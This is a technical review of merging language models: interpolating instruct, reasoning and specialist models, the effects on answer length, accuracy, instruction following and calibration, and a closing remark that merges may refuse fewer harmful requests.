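| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4 | 90.0 | 22,813 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 65.8 | 9,114 | about 100% |

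Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. In the first, below λ = 0.4, the merged model almost never writes the marker, but its behaviour already changes. It solves 27 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, compared with 23 for the Instruct model, although its average accuracy rises by only nine points. On GPQA, its answers become ten times as long and its accuracy rises by 20 points. Its instruction following gets worse.

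As the interpolation coefficient increases from 0.4 to 0.6, the thinking ratio jumps from almost nothing to about 100%. Mean@64 on AIME rises from 55.8 to 71.0 while Pass@64 stays at 90.0, so the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Its IFEval score recovers to 85.9, and its answers on that benchmark shrink to less than a quarter of their length at 0.4.

Above 0.6, every answer contains explicit reasoning, and on AIME the reasoning keeps getting longer. AIME accuracy rises by more than nine points between 0.6 and 0.8, although Wu and colleagues describe the gains above 0.6 as slight. Their description is accurate for IFEval and GPQA. Scores on all three tests stop improving beyond 0.8. The model at 0.8 matches the Thinking model on AIME with 23% fewer tokens.

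The Instruct model contributes more to this result than shorter answers. Wu and colleagues also merged the Thinking model with the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base at λ = 0.8. Pass@64 on AIME was again 93.3, but Mean@64 was only 67.7. With the hybrid Qwen3-4B in place of the Instruct model, Mean@64 was 81.9, using 19,963 tokens per answer. The choice of second model, which had only a fifth of the weight, therefore had a large effect on how reliably the merged model reached answers within its ability.

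Wu and colleagues conclude that interpolation beats more elaborate merging methods, the best of which scored 69.6 on AIME. But they tried five values of λ for interpolation and only one or two settings for each of the others. Lan and colleagues varied the strength of seven methods on the same Qwen3 models and found that none consistently gave a better balance of accuracy and length, so the strength of the merge matters more than the method.

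### Why the middle is risky

On IFEval, the model merged at λ = 0.4, which a developer might choose as a compromise, follows instructions less well than either parent and writes three times as many tokens as the Thinking model.

The thinking ratio counts markers, but a model can reason at length without writing one. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether the model considers itself smart and tells it to reply with one of three set phrases. The Instruct model replies with only a phrase. The interpolated model at 0.4 first writes a paragraph of deliberation, much like the Thinking model's, but closes it with the wrong marker. Software that hides reasoning from users would not detect where the answer begins, and an automatic format check would treat the deliberation as part of the answer. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop on IFEval to prompts that limit reply length, which is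 consistent with the deliberation being counted towards it.

At λ = 0.5, the merged model met the instructions at least once in eight attempts for 93.0% of prompts, compared with 89.5% for the Instruct model. However, its average was only 68.8, so it can follow nearly all the instructions but does so unreliably. About 30% of its answers lack the marker. Different sampling settings do not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tried twelve combinations at λ = 0.4, and the IFEval score stayed between 69.7 and 71.3.

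Merges near the middle can be worse for other pairs of models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that follows instructions poorly, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length. The table shows accuracy, with tokens per answer in brackets, on five mathematics tests in rough order of difficulty.

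| Test | Short-answer parent | Merged, λ = 0.5 | Reasoning parent | Thinking ratio of merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3 (1,007) | 91.9 (617) | 89.6 (1,886) | 71% |
| MATH-500 | 52.0 (1,268) | 83.6 (2,338) | 86.0 (5,881) | 13% |
| AMC 2023 | 42.5 (1,463) | 72.5 (4,462) | 87.5 (8,600) | 8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 (1,470) | 20.0 (15,330) | 43.3 (17,887) | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 (1,104) | 20.0 (10,665) | 30.0 (21,681) | 0% |

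On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the merged model scores higher than both parent models, with shorter outputs than either. On AIME 2024, its outputs are ten times as long as the Instruct parent's, but it solves no more problems. A developer who tested only on GSM8K would choose this merge without seeing its poor result on AIME.

Yang and colleagues describe the path between the parents as smooth and monotonic, meaning accuracy and length both rise steadily with λ. Their averages over the five tests support this, but individual tests do not always follow the pattern. For example, AIME 2024 accuracy was higher at λ = 0.3 (23.3) than at λ = 0.5.

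### Thresholds move with the model and the test

The second stage covers λ from 0.4 to 0.6 for Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues found that it covers 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct merged with DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same size, it covers 0.4 to 0.8.

A coefficient that works for one model can be a poor choice for another. At λ = 0.6, the 4B merge had recovered on IFEval and wrote the marker in nearly every answer. At the same λ, the 30B merge had its lowest IFEval score, 78.8 against 83.4 for its Instruct parent, though this dip was much shallower than the 4B merge's. It wrote the marker in only 48% of its AIME answers. The 30B merge needed λ = 0.9 to match its Thinking parent on AIME, with a Mean@64 of 86.0 against 85.0, and it then used only 8% fewer tokens.

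The threshold also depends on the question. At λ = 0.55, the 30B merge wrote the marker in about 34% of its IFEval and GPQA answers but in only 1.5% of its AIME answers. Lan and colleagues then measured accuracy more closely, in steps of 0.01 from λ = 0.60 to 0.70, with 20 runs of each experiment. For the 30B pair, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose mainly between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it rose between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three competitions, it began to rise only around 0.69. The order was similar for the 4B pair.

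This sudden change in behaviour comes from a gradual change inside the model. Yang and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, for 50 MATH-500 problems and several values of λ. Position along the main direction of variation in those hidden states had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. The behaviour probably changes more suddenly because of how logits are converted into probabilities. If the marker's logit rises steadily from 4 below its only serious rival's to 4 above it, the marker's probability goes from 2% to 98%, with most of the change in the middle. Each token also affects the ones that follow, so one different choice can change the rest of an answer.

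### Changes in writing and reasoning style

Most of these tests have answers that a program can check, but Lan and colleagues also used a creative writing benchmark, where scores fell at some merge strengths. They attributed this mainly to the mixed answer formats described earlier and found that the writing itself had not become worse. This suggests that the model's underlying ability was intact, but a user would still receive a badly formatted story.

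Merging can also change how a model approaches a problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, trained two versions of a 7B reasoning model with reinforcement learning, one on multiple-choice questions and the other on questions with free-form answers. The multiple-choice version tended to compare several possible solutions early on, while the free-form version followed one line of reasoning and checked it repeatedly. The free-form version wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice version.

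To describe such differences, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o list contrasting strategies found in the answers of several reasoning models. They grouped the 4,057 contrasts into six dimensions and had GPT-4o classify each answer on all six. Human annotators judged 92% to 97% of the results reasonable, depending on the step.

They then interpolated between the two versions. On MATH-500, the share of answers that worked upwards from details, rather than downwards from general principles, fell from nearly 85% at one end to about 15% at the other. Changes were more moderate on GPQA-Diamond, and on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, several strategies changed places near the midpoint. The experiment shows that two merges with the same accuracy and length could still reason in different ways. However, both parents were reasoning models, so it does not test interpolation between an Instruct and a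 Thinking model.

Lan and colleagues suggest that a merged model can beat its Thinking parent because the parent was trained for too long, at least for these benchmarks. Its accuracy had stopped improving, and further training only made its answers longer. Adding some of the Instruct model's weights would then return the Thinking model to an earlier point in its training. This hypothesis extends their idea that merged models resemble training checkpoints, and again the only evidence is that the curves look similar.

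The hypothesis fits the results at λ = 0.8 better than those at 0.4. For it to hold at 0.4, an Instruct model gradually trained to reason would have to follow instructions worse partway through training than at the start or end. That is possible, but comparing merged models directly with real intermediate checkpoints would provide much stronger evidence.

### Does shorter reasoning cost accuracy?

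Reports differ on whether long-to-short merging reduces accuracy. Zhu and Li cite a study led by Han Wu in which some merging methods halved the length of a 7B model's answers with no loss of accuracy. *Outlier Matters* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that traditional methods lose around 10% in accuracy. Both groups merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The 10% loss is relative. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model averaged 58.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, while the plain average of the two models scored 52.6 with answers 43% shorter. Task arithmetic scored 53.6. It matched the reasoning model on GSM8K, at 89.5, but solved seven of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 to the reasoning model's 13. Those six problems account for 3.3 of the 4.7 points it lost on average, so a set of easier tests would have shown almost no loss.

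The amount of shortening also matters. The next table shows averages over the five mathematics tests Yang and colleagues used, with length as a percentage of the reasoning parent's.

| λ | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B length | 7B pair accuracy | 7B pair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 36% | 52.0 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 53% | 57.6 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 73% | 66.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 88.2 | 100% | 67.3 | 100% |

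For both pairs, λ = 0.7 removes about 30% of the tokens with a small gain or loss in accuracy, while cutting the length roughly in half lowers accuracy by three points for one pair and ten for the other. Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *QA-Merging*, found the same pattern for Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks. Plain averaging cut the length by 46% and lowered average accuracy from 79.3 to 73.5. GSM8K hardly changed, but AIME 2025 fell from 80.3 to 57.8. Merging can therefore remove some unnecessary reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy, but larger cuts reduce accuracy on the hardest problems.

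The effect of merging may also depend on model size. Zhu and Li report that Han Wu's group found that models with about 1.5 billion weights have trouble acquiring long reasoning through merging, and that it is hard to shorten the answers of models with 14 or 32 billion weights without losing accuracy.

The evidence for small models depends heavily on how researchers test them. Zhong and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same size, and the merged model scored 84.5 on GSM8K and 76.2 on MATH-500. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.8 and 68.2 for an average of the same two models. The two measurements differ by about eight points on each benchmark, which is more than most of the differences between merging methods.

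Zhu and colleagues tested larger models by merging Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. The model merged by task arithmetic gave longer answers than the DeepSeek model on two of three benchmarks and was less accurate on two of the three. This fits the reported difficulty of merging large models, although QwQ-32B writes especially long answers and may have caused the extra length.

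A merged model can also lose some of the short-answer parent's abilities. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.1 on GSM8K and DeepSeek's reasoning version of it scored 73.1. None of the eight merged models scored above 75.0.

### The outlier explanation

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to outliers, numbers inside a layer that are more than five times the average. They report that the reasoning model produces more extreme outliers than its short-answer parent for the same input. When a merge mixes the two sets of weights, the differing patterns interfere with each other. Outliers were rare overall and most common in the first and last layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

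They tested the idea in two ways. First, they divided the weights of selected layers in the reasoning model by a factor s before merging, which shrinks those layers' outputs. Some values of s between 1.00 and 1.08 improved the merged model. Second, they lowered the merge coefficient separately in layers with many outliers and in layers with few. Accuracy fell much faster when they lowered it in the layers with many outliers, by as much as 40%.

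Both experiments fit the explanation but don't rule out others. Dividing a layer's weights by s shrinks everything the layer computes, not just the outliers. The layers with many outliers are mostly at the two ends of the network, so their position may matter more than the outliers.

Their method, ORCA, has three parts, which developers can add to existing merging formulas:

1. It divides the weights of each layer j in the reasoning model by a factor that depends on the largest weight in that layer of each parent:

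$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac{\max|W_{\text{reasoning},j}|}{\max|W_{\text{short},j}|}}$$

2. It gives layers with more outliers a higher merge coefficient, within 0.1 of the chosen value. It finds the outliers by running 128 sample questions through the model.
3. While the merged model is in use, it adjusts the coefficients in a few layers according to the outliers in the current input.

On their own, these parts raised average accuracy by about 1.2, 1.5 and 0.6 points. The best version scored 57.4, compared with 58.3 for the reasoning model, and its answers were 56% shorter (1,696 tokens versus 3,817). The strongest earlier method scored 55.0. Almost half of that 2.4-point lead comes from solving two more AIME problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

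The choice of layers had a clearer effect. When Zhu and colleagues made the coefficients rise steadily from the first layer to the last, average accuracy fell from 53.6 to 45.6. Accuracy was 47.2 with coefficients that fell steadily, 52.7 with random ones, and 54.9 with ones based on outliers. The worst allocation therefore lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, while the best raised it by only 1.3.

### Choosing coefficients for each question or layer

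A single λ is a compromise between easy questions, which need little reasoning, and hard ones, which need a lot. Yang and colleagues' method, DAMI, keeps both parent models and merges them anew for each question, choosing λ in one of two ways.

One uses a small additional model trained on comparisons between coefficients on about a thousand questions. The model favors the coefficient with higher accuracy or, when accuracy is nearly equal, the one with shorter answers.

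The other needs no training. It has each parent give an immediate answer and measures its confidence C, the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each step of that answer. It then combines the two parents' confidence:

$$S=1-\frac{C_I+C_T}{2}+|C_I-C_T|,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-0.3)/0.3}}$$

C_I is the Instruct model's value and C_T is the Thinking model's. λ is 0.30 when both are 0.95 and rises to 0.66 when both are 0.5. It rises further when the two values differ, reaching 0.86 for values of 0.9 and 0.4.

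| Method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B length | 7B pair accuracy | 7B pair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking or reasoning parent | 88.2 | 100% | 67.3 | 100% |
| Fixed λ = 0.7 | 89.9 | 73% | 66.2 | 69% |
| DAMI, learned from comparisons | 91.6 | 71% | 69.6 | 71% |
| DAMI, based on confidence | 90.7 | 60% | 68.9 | 66% |

Choosing λ for each question scored 0.8 to 3.4 points higher than the best fixed value, at a similar or shorter length. On Qwen3-4B, the learned version used explicit thinking for 25% of GSM8K questions and more than 90% of AIME problems, as intended. A simpler approach, in which the Instruct model rated each question's difficulty, reached 88.2 on Qwen3-4B but only 48.7 on the 7B pair.

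DAMI's advantage over the Thinking model is less certain. Its best score on AIME 2025 was 83.3. Yang and colleagues measured the Qwen3-4B Thinking model at 71.7 on that test, but Wu and colleagues got 80.4 and Zhong and colleagues 80.3, which would reduce DAMI's lead from almost 12 points to about three. The tests covered only mathematics and questions about images and videos, not instruction following, where a moderately difficult prompt could receive a λ in the risky middle range.

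DAMI is also more complicated to run than an ordinary merge. Combining the weights takes about 5.3 seconds per question, or less than one second if both parents stay in the graphics card's memory. Even with this delay, the two versions were 1.46 and 1.86 times as fast as the Thinking model in a test on MATH-500, because their answers were shorter. But a server must store both models, and questions with different coefficients cannot share the same set of weights.

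With QA-Merging, Zhong and colleagues instead tried to build the choice into one fixed model. They sampled 12 answers from each parent to 128 questions and labelled each question with the parent that was right more often or, in a tie, the one with shorter answers. In the 30% of layers where the parents' hidden states differed most, they trained a separate coefficient for every weight, so that the merged model's hidden states would resemble those of the preferred parent for each question. They averaged the remaining layers and added a correction that they calculated directly. The whole process took about 21 minutes for a 1.5B model, compared with at least eight hours for the training-based methods in the same study.

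For the 1.5B pair, the merged model averaged 44.9 in accuracy, slightly above the reasoning model's 44.3, and used 70.5% fewer tokens. For Qwen3-4B, merging lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 76.4 and shortened outputs by 48.5%. The merged model scored 67.8 on AIME 2025, ten points better than plain averaging but 12.5 below the Thinking model.

The 128 questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which were also among the tests, so some results are probably inflated. At 1.5B, QA-Merging beat plain averaging by 8.9 points on AIME 2024 but scored the same on AIME 2025, whose problems it had not used. The gain on AIME 2025 at 4B is better evidence that the method works on new questions.

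Part of the shortening at 1.5B may also come from a limit on output length. The reasoning model averaged 17,465 tokens on AIME 2024, while 12 of the 13 shortened models, made with very different methods, averaged between 3,400 and 4,100. A limit cannot explain all of the shortening, because two of them produced more than that on AIME 2025.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues choose one coefficient per layer. They set the overall level by trying four values on 64 GSM8K questions, then decide how the layers should differ without using any questions. For each layer, they estimate how sharply the loss curves by feeding the model random tokens, and multiply this estimate by the squared distance between the parents' weights. Layers with a larger product get a larger share of the reasoning model. The same two quantities limit the extra loss at the midpoint of a merge.

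The paper reports an average of 48.8 on six mathematics tests at 1.5B parameters, compared with 47.3 for the reasoning model, and answers that are 60% shorter. It has errors that call for caution. One competing method's average is more than a point lower than its six scores imply. The claimed maximum reduction of 93.1% would mean answers of about 364 tokens, a third as long as the short-answer parent's, although accuracy at that setting was close to that parent's.

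The methods also differ on which layers need special treatment. Zhu and colleagues and Yu, Zhang and colleagues give the greatest weight to layers at the two ends of the network. Zhong and colleagues found that hidden states differ most in the middle and later layers, and Yang and colleagues found the same for weights. Outliers, curvature and distance are different properties, and a layer can score high on one and low on another. Each group reports better results than plain averaging, so we cannot tell from these gains which measure best identifies the layers that matter for reasoning.

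## Merging specialists with general models: lost reasoning and changed confidence

Developers also merge reasoning models with models specialized in medicine, finance or programming, to combine reasoning with subject knowledge. Another common use of merging is to average a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the checkpoint it came from, to recover abilities lost in fine-tuning.

### Adding a specialist to a reasoning model

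DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model is strong in mathematics but scores only 30.2 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a medical model of the same size, scores 53.5 on MedQA but solves none of the AIME 2024 math problems. In *RCP-Merging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged the two models using ten existing methods. All ten merged models had lower average scores across eight tests than either original model.

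The model merged by linear interpolation scored 20.2 on MedQA and 46.4 on GSM8K, compared with 69.4 on GSM8K for the plain Qwen2.5-7B. Many merged models also produced gibberish. GPT-4 judged 82.3% of the TIES merge's answers to be gibberish. Yang, Wang and colleagues blame the common assumption that large weight changes matter most. They think the specialist's large changes overwrite smaller ones that long reasoning depends on.

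The method starts from the complete reasoning model and adds only some of the specialist's changes. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as a weight changes.

1. It runs medical examples through the specialist and estimates how much each weight helps. The estimate, S, is the weight times its gradient, and it is negative if setting the weight to zero would raise the loss.
2. It runs reasoning examples through the reasoning model and averages the squared gradient of each weight. This average, F, is high for weights that strongly affect reasoning.
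3. It calculates a penalty for moving each weight from the reasoning model's value to the specialist's, and adds it to S:

$$C = S + \lambda_r\cdot\tfrac12 F\,(\theta_{\text{specialist}}-\theta_{\text{reasoning}})^2$$

4. It accepts the specialist's change to a weight if C is negative for more than half of the medical examples. It then adds the accepted changes to the reasoning model.

Suppose a weight has S = −0.02 and its values in the two models differ by 0.1. With F = 10 and λᵣ = 0.3, the value used for the 7B models, the penalty is 0.015 and C is −0.005, so the method accepts the change. With F = 20, the penalty doubles, C becomes +0.01 and the reasoning model's weight stays as it was. (The paper's own formula takes the absolute value of S, which would make C positive or zero for every weight and reject every change. The method makes sense only if S keeps its sign.)

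*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), also led by Junyao Yang, presents a second method, which starts from the common ancestor instead.

1. It subtracts the ancestor from both parents to get two task vectors.
2. It runs 100 examples of each skill through the matching parent and averages the size of each weight's gradient.
3. It selects the 5% of weights with the highest gradients in the specialist and the 5% with the lowest gradients in the reasoning model.
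4. It drops any weight that appears in both selections, so that no weight receives changes from both parents.
5. It adds the selected changes to the ancestor at full strength. At least 90% of the weights keep the ancestor's values.

The choice of low gradients is based on an experiment in which Yang, Qian and colleagues added only part of the reasoning model's changes to Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the 10% with the lowest gradients gave a GSM8K score of 83.2, while adding the changes with the highest gradients made the model collapse. They conclude that reasoning ability lies mainly in low-gradient weights.

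This seems to contradict RCP-Merging, which protects the weights with high gradients because reasoning supposedly depends on them. But if a weight has a low gradient, changing it slightly also does little harm. Both methods may work because they avoid disturbing sensitive weights, wherever the reasoning ability is stored.

### How much reasoning survives

The RCP-Merging and ReasonAny papers merged the same medical and reasoning models. Each pair of figures in the table lists the one from the RCP-Merging paper first. PubMedQA consists of questions about medical research abstracts.

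| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical parent | 81.5 / 69.4 | 0.0 / 6.7 | 51.0 / 51.0 | 53.5 / 54.5 |
| Reasoning parent | 86.7 / 87.2 | 56.7 / 60.0 | 38.0 / 38.0 | 30.2 / 30.2 |
| Linear | 46.4 / 50.4 | 0.0 / 16.7 | 34.0 / 14.6 | 20.2 / 33.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.5 / 62.2 | 0.0 / 26.7 | 31.0 / 22.8 | 39.3 / 33.3 |
| TIES | 40.6 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 22.5 / 11.0 | 22.5 / 30.8 |
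| The paper's own method | 84.3 / 73.8 | 33.3 / 36.7 | 55.5 / 49.6 | 54.1 / 48.0 |

Each new method clearly beats the standard ones and keeps most of the medical knowledge. But RCP-Merging solves only 10 of the 30 AIME problems, while its reasoning parent solves 17, so the RCP-Merging paper's claim that the method does not significantly harm reasoning holds only for easier tests. RCP-Merging's answers were still gibberish 14.3% of the time. The older method also scores better on medical tests, and Yang, Qian and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

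Results for finance were similar. When Yang, Wang and colleagues merged a finance model with the reasoning model, their method scored 59.2 on financial questions, compared with 58.7 for the specialist. On GSM8K it scored 82.0, compared with 16.6 for linear interpolation. ReasonAny also scored 82.0 on GSM8K in a separate merge of the two models, but linear interpolation scored 69.3 in that comparison.

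The standard methods' scores are unreliable, because two measurements of the same merge can differ this much. The ReasonAny paper also reports the same scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two science tests for each of its linear, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE merges, whether the merge uses the medical model or a safety-tuned one. Merges with different models are unlikely to have scores that match to two decimal places on all four tests, so some of these figures are probably copying errors.

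ReasonAny's test at 14 billion weights merged a reasoning model with a safety-tuned model rather than a subject specialist. On GSM8K, the reasoning parent scored 86.4, ReasonAny 85.4, task arithmetic 82.0 and linear merging 50.6. ReasonAny therefore led task arithmetic by only 3.4 points. The linear merge scored 80.8 on MATH-500, which is harder. A model that had lost its ability to reason would not do better on harder problems, so the low GSM8K score may come largely from the answer format or the scoring.

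The 14B merges' loss of reasoning ability shows more clearly on AIME. The reasoning parent solved 19 of the 30 problems, while the ReasonAny merge solved 14, the task arithmetic merge 11 and the linear merge 4.

The most extreme failures occurred only at 7B. With the safety-tuned partner, the TIES merge had a perplexity of about 2,400 and the DARE merge more than 500,000. At 14B, the same methods gave 6.8 and 6.3, both lower than the reasoning parent's 10.6. A likely reason is that DeepSeek built its 14B reasoning model directly on Qwen2.5-14B but its 7B model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had long additional training on mathematical text.

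Both papers subtract the plain Qwen2.5-7B, so their 7B reasoning task vector also contains all of that mathematical training. Yu and colleagues had found that DARE stops working after changes of this kind. But the choice of ancestor cannot explain every failure, because DeepSeek built its 8B reasoning model directly on Llama-3.1-8B, and a DARE merge of that model still scored only 0.5 on GSM8K despite normal perplexity.

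### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its ancestor

A reasoning model can also lose its reasoning through ordinary fine-tuning. Most collections of human-written solutions contain answers without the thinking behind them, and a model trained on these collections learns to answer immediately. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion weights on such data, then merged each one with its original version.

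One training set had 6,761 Rust programming tasks, each with a solution that passed its tests ten times in a row. The other had 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts. After fine-tuning, the models reasoned before only 49.2% of their answers on the Rust task and 34.0% on the summarisation task.

The researchers merged the models by linear interpolation, where λ is the fine-tuned model's share. They chose the highest λ at which the merged model still reasoned on a set of sample prompts. This was their only check, and it takes about 20 tokens per answer. Heavier fine-tuning generally led to a lower λ. Olmo 3 never stopped reasoning in the main experiments, so its λ was 1 and merging left the fine-tuned model unchanged. The other three models had the following results on Rust. "Other tests" is the average of MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and IFBench, which tests instruction following.

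| Model | Rust: original | Rust: fine-tuned | Rust: merged | Other tests: original | Other tests: fine-tuned | Other tests: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| Apriel-15B | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The merged versions of OpenThinker and Apriel outperformed both the original and the fine-tuned models. DeepSeek's model lost almost half of its fine-tuning gain on Rust after merging. Across all four models, the merged versions beat the originals by 5.6 points on Rust and 2.6 on summaries, and they reasoned before 99.7% of their answers.

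In one severe case, training on summaries cut OpenThinker's MATH-500 score from 84.8 to 14.7, and merging brought it back to 83.3. Two other merging formulas, SLERP and TIES, gave similar results to linear interpolation on Rust. Merging takes about five minutes and costs about 27 cents per model. However, it brought no significant gain in early trials with mathematical proofs, where the quality of the reasoning itself matters.

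Stopping training early was a poor substitute. In five of six cases, the share of answers with reasoning fell below 90% within the first quarter of training, before the model had learned much of the new task. Models whose training stopped at that point scored on average 7.1 points lower on Rust and 11.3 points lower on summaries than fully fine-tuned models.

Merging also shortened the reasoning. As λ rose from 0 to 0.6 for DeepSeek's model, its average reasoning on Rust problems fell from 2,144 tokens to about 1,321, while its score on MBRP, the Rust test, rose from 30.6 to 44.2. These results alone don't show that shorter reasoning made the model better at programming.

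The researchers reject that conclusion because a higher λ also brings in more of the Rust training and increases forgetting, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of shorter reasoning. Across all models that still reasoned, they found no significant correlation between reasoning length and score on the new task. To test length on its own, they would have to change it while holding the weights fixed.

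They did run a related test on whether a model reasons at all, in which they prevented the fine-tuned models from leaving the reasoning section empty. This did not return scores on the other tests to their original level in any of six cases, and it lowered OpenThinker's score on summaries from 91.6 to 52.7. Having text in the reasoning section is therefore not enough to recover the lost performance. Merging also restores weights the model uses to reason well.

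### Repairs by model developers

Developers use the same kind of repair when they build models for release. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a small model that the company trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and extended to 128,000 in use. Later training on preferred and rejected answers made it worse at handling long texts. The team averaged several of the resulting checkpoints and merged that average with an earlier checkpoint that still handled long texts well. Weights of 0.9 for the average and 0.1 for the earlier checkpoint worked best. The merged model regained the pretrained model's score on RULER, a test of long-text ability, for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

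Arcee, the company behind mergekit, has used merging to balance performance on long and short texts. Its *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length* describes extending a 4.5B model's context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens with a mix of merging and distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Arcee's *GLM 4 32B Base 32K* describes applying this work to a larger model by training it on long texts, repeatedly merging checkpoints, and distilling from the original model to recover its ability on short texts. Arcee used these techniques together, so its results don't show how much of the recovery came from merging.

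### Confidence after merging

Merging a model with its ancestor also changes how confident it is in its answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps according to group size:

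$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 0.15. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the questions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

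Pretrained models are often well calibrated, and instruction training makes them overconfident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured this for seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the pretrained models and between 0.33 and 0.66 after instruction training, while accuracy changed by at most three points. On GPQA, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, which explains most of the error.

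They then interpolated between the two versions of each model. The table shows their SLERP merges, where λ is the share of the instruction-trained model. The last column is accuracy on the hardest MATH competition problems.

| Model | λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
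| | 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| | 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 43.6 | 0.063 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| | 0.5 | 45.5 | 0.148 | 51.4 | 28.7 |
| | 0.9 | 45.0 | 0.277 | 56.8 | 35.8 |
| | 1 | 43.1 | 0.451 | 71.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 32.7 | 0.059 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| | 0.5 | 36.5 | 0.049 | 23.7 | 11.5 |
| | 0.9 | 37.7 | 0.064 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| | 1 | 37.7 | 0.191 | 73.0 | 19.9 |

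Gemma and Qwen models merged halfway between the two versions (λ = 0.5) are more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, and their calibration error is at most half that of the instruction-trained parent. Hu and colleagues found larger gains in larger models. The best merges of the 12B and 27B Gemma models beat their instruction-trained parents by more than four points. The researchers suggest λ = 0.5 as a simple default.

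This is true of the knowledge tests but not of the model as a whole. At λ = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B loses 30 points on IFEval and 13 on hard mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B loses almost half of its IFEval score at λ = 0.9, where only a tenth of the pretrained model is mixed in. The Gemma models lose much less at that setting, so a developer has to find a safe λ for each model. The merges also did worse on a toxicity test, so developers need to check more than calibration.

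IFEval scores also varied with the merging formula, even though SLERP and linear interpolation give nearly the same weights for models this closely related. At λ = 0.8, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.0 with SLERP and 36.4 with linear interpolation, while its MMLU-Pro scores differed by only 0.2 points. Either small weight differences can break instruction following in this range of λ, or the measurement is unstable.

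If confidence is the only problem, a developer can use temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. This makes a model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. Hu and colleagues note that it cannot raise accuracy and needs labelled examples for each task. It also cannot improve the variety or quality of longer answers. Merging did improve one task of this kind, predicting how groups of people would answer survey questions. The best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for its instruction-trained parent and 7.7 for its pretrained one. But temperature scaling does not change the weights, so it avoids the losses in instruction following and mathematics that come with merging.

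Performance and calibration both got worse when Hu and colleagues moved Gemma-3-12B in the opposite direction, past its instruction-trained version to λ = 2. Its IFEval score fell to 10.3 and its accuracy on hard mathematics to 0.6. Its calibration error on MMLU-Pro rose to 0.67 because it stayed highly confident while getting almost nine in ten answers wrong.

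## What merging does to refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. This training changes the weights, and most merging formulas treat these changes the same way as those from any other fine-tuning. A merged model can therefore keep its knowledge and reasoning but refuse fewer harmful requests, and tests of mathematics or instruction following would not reveal the difference.

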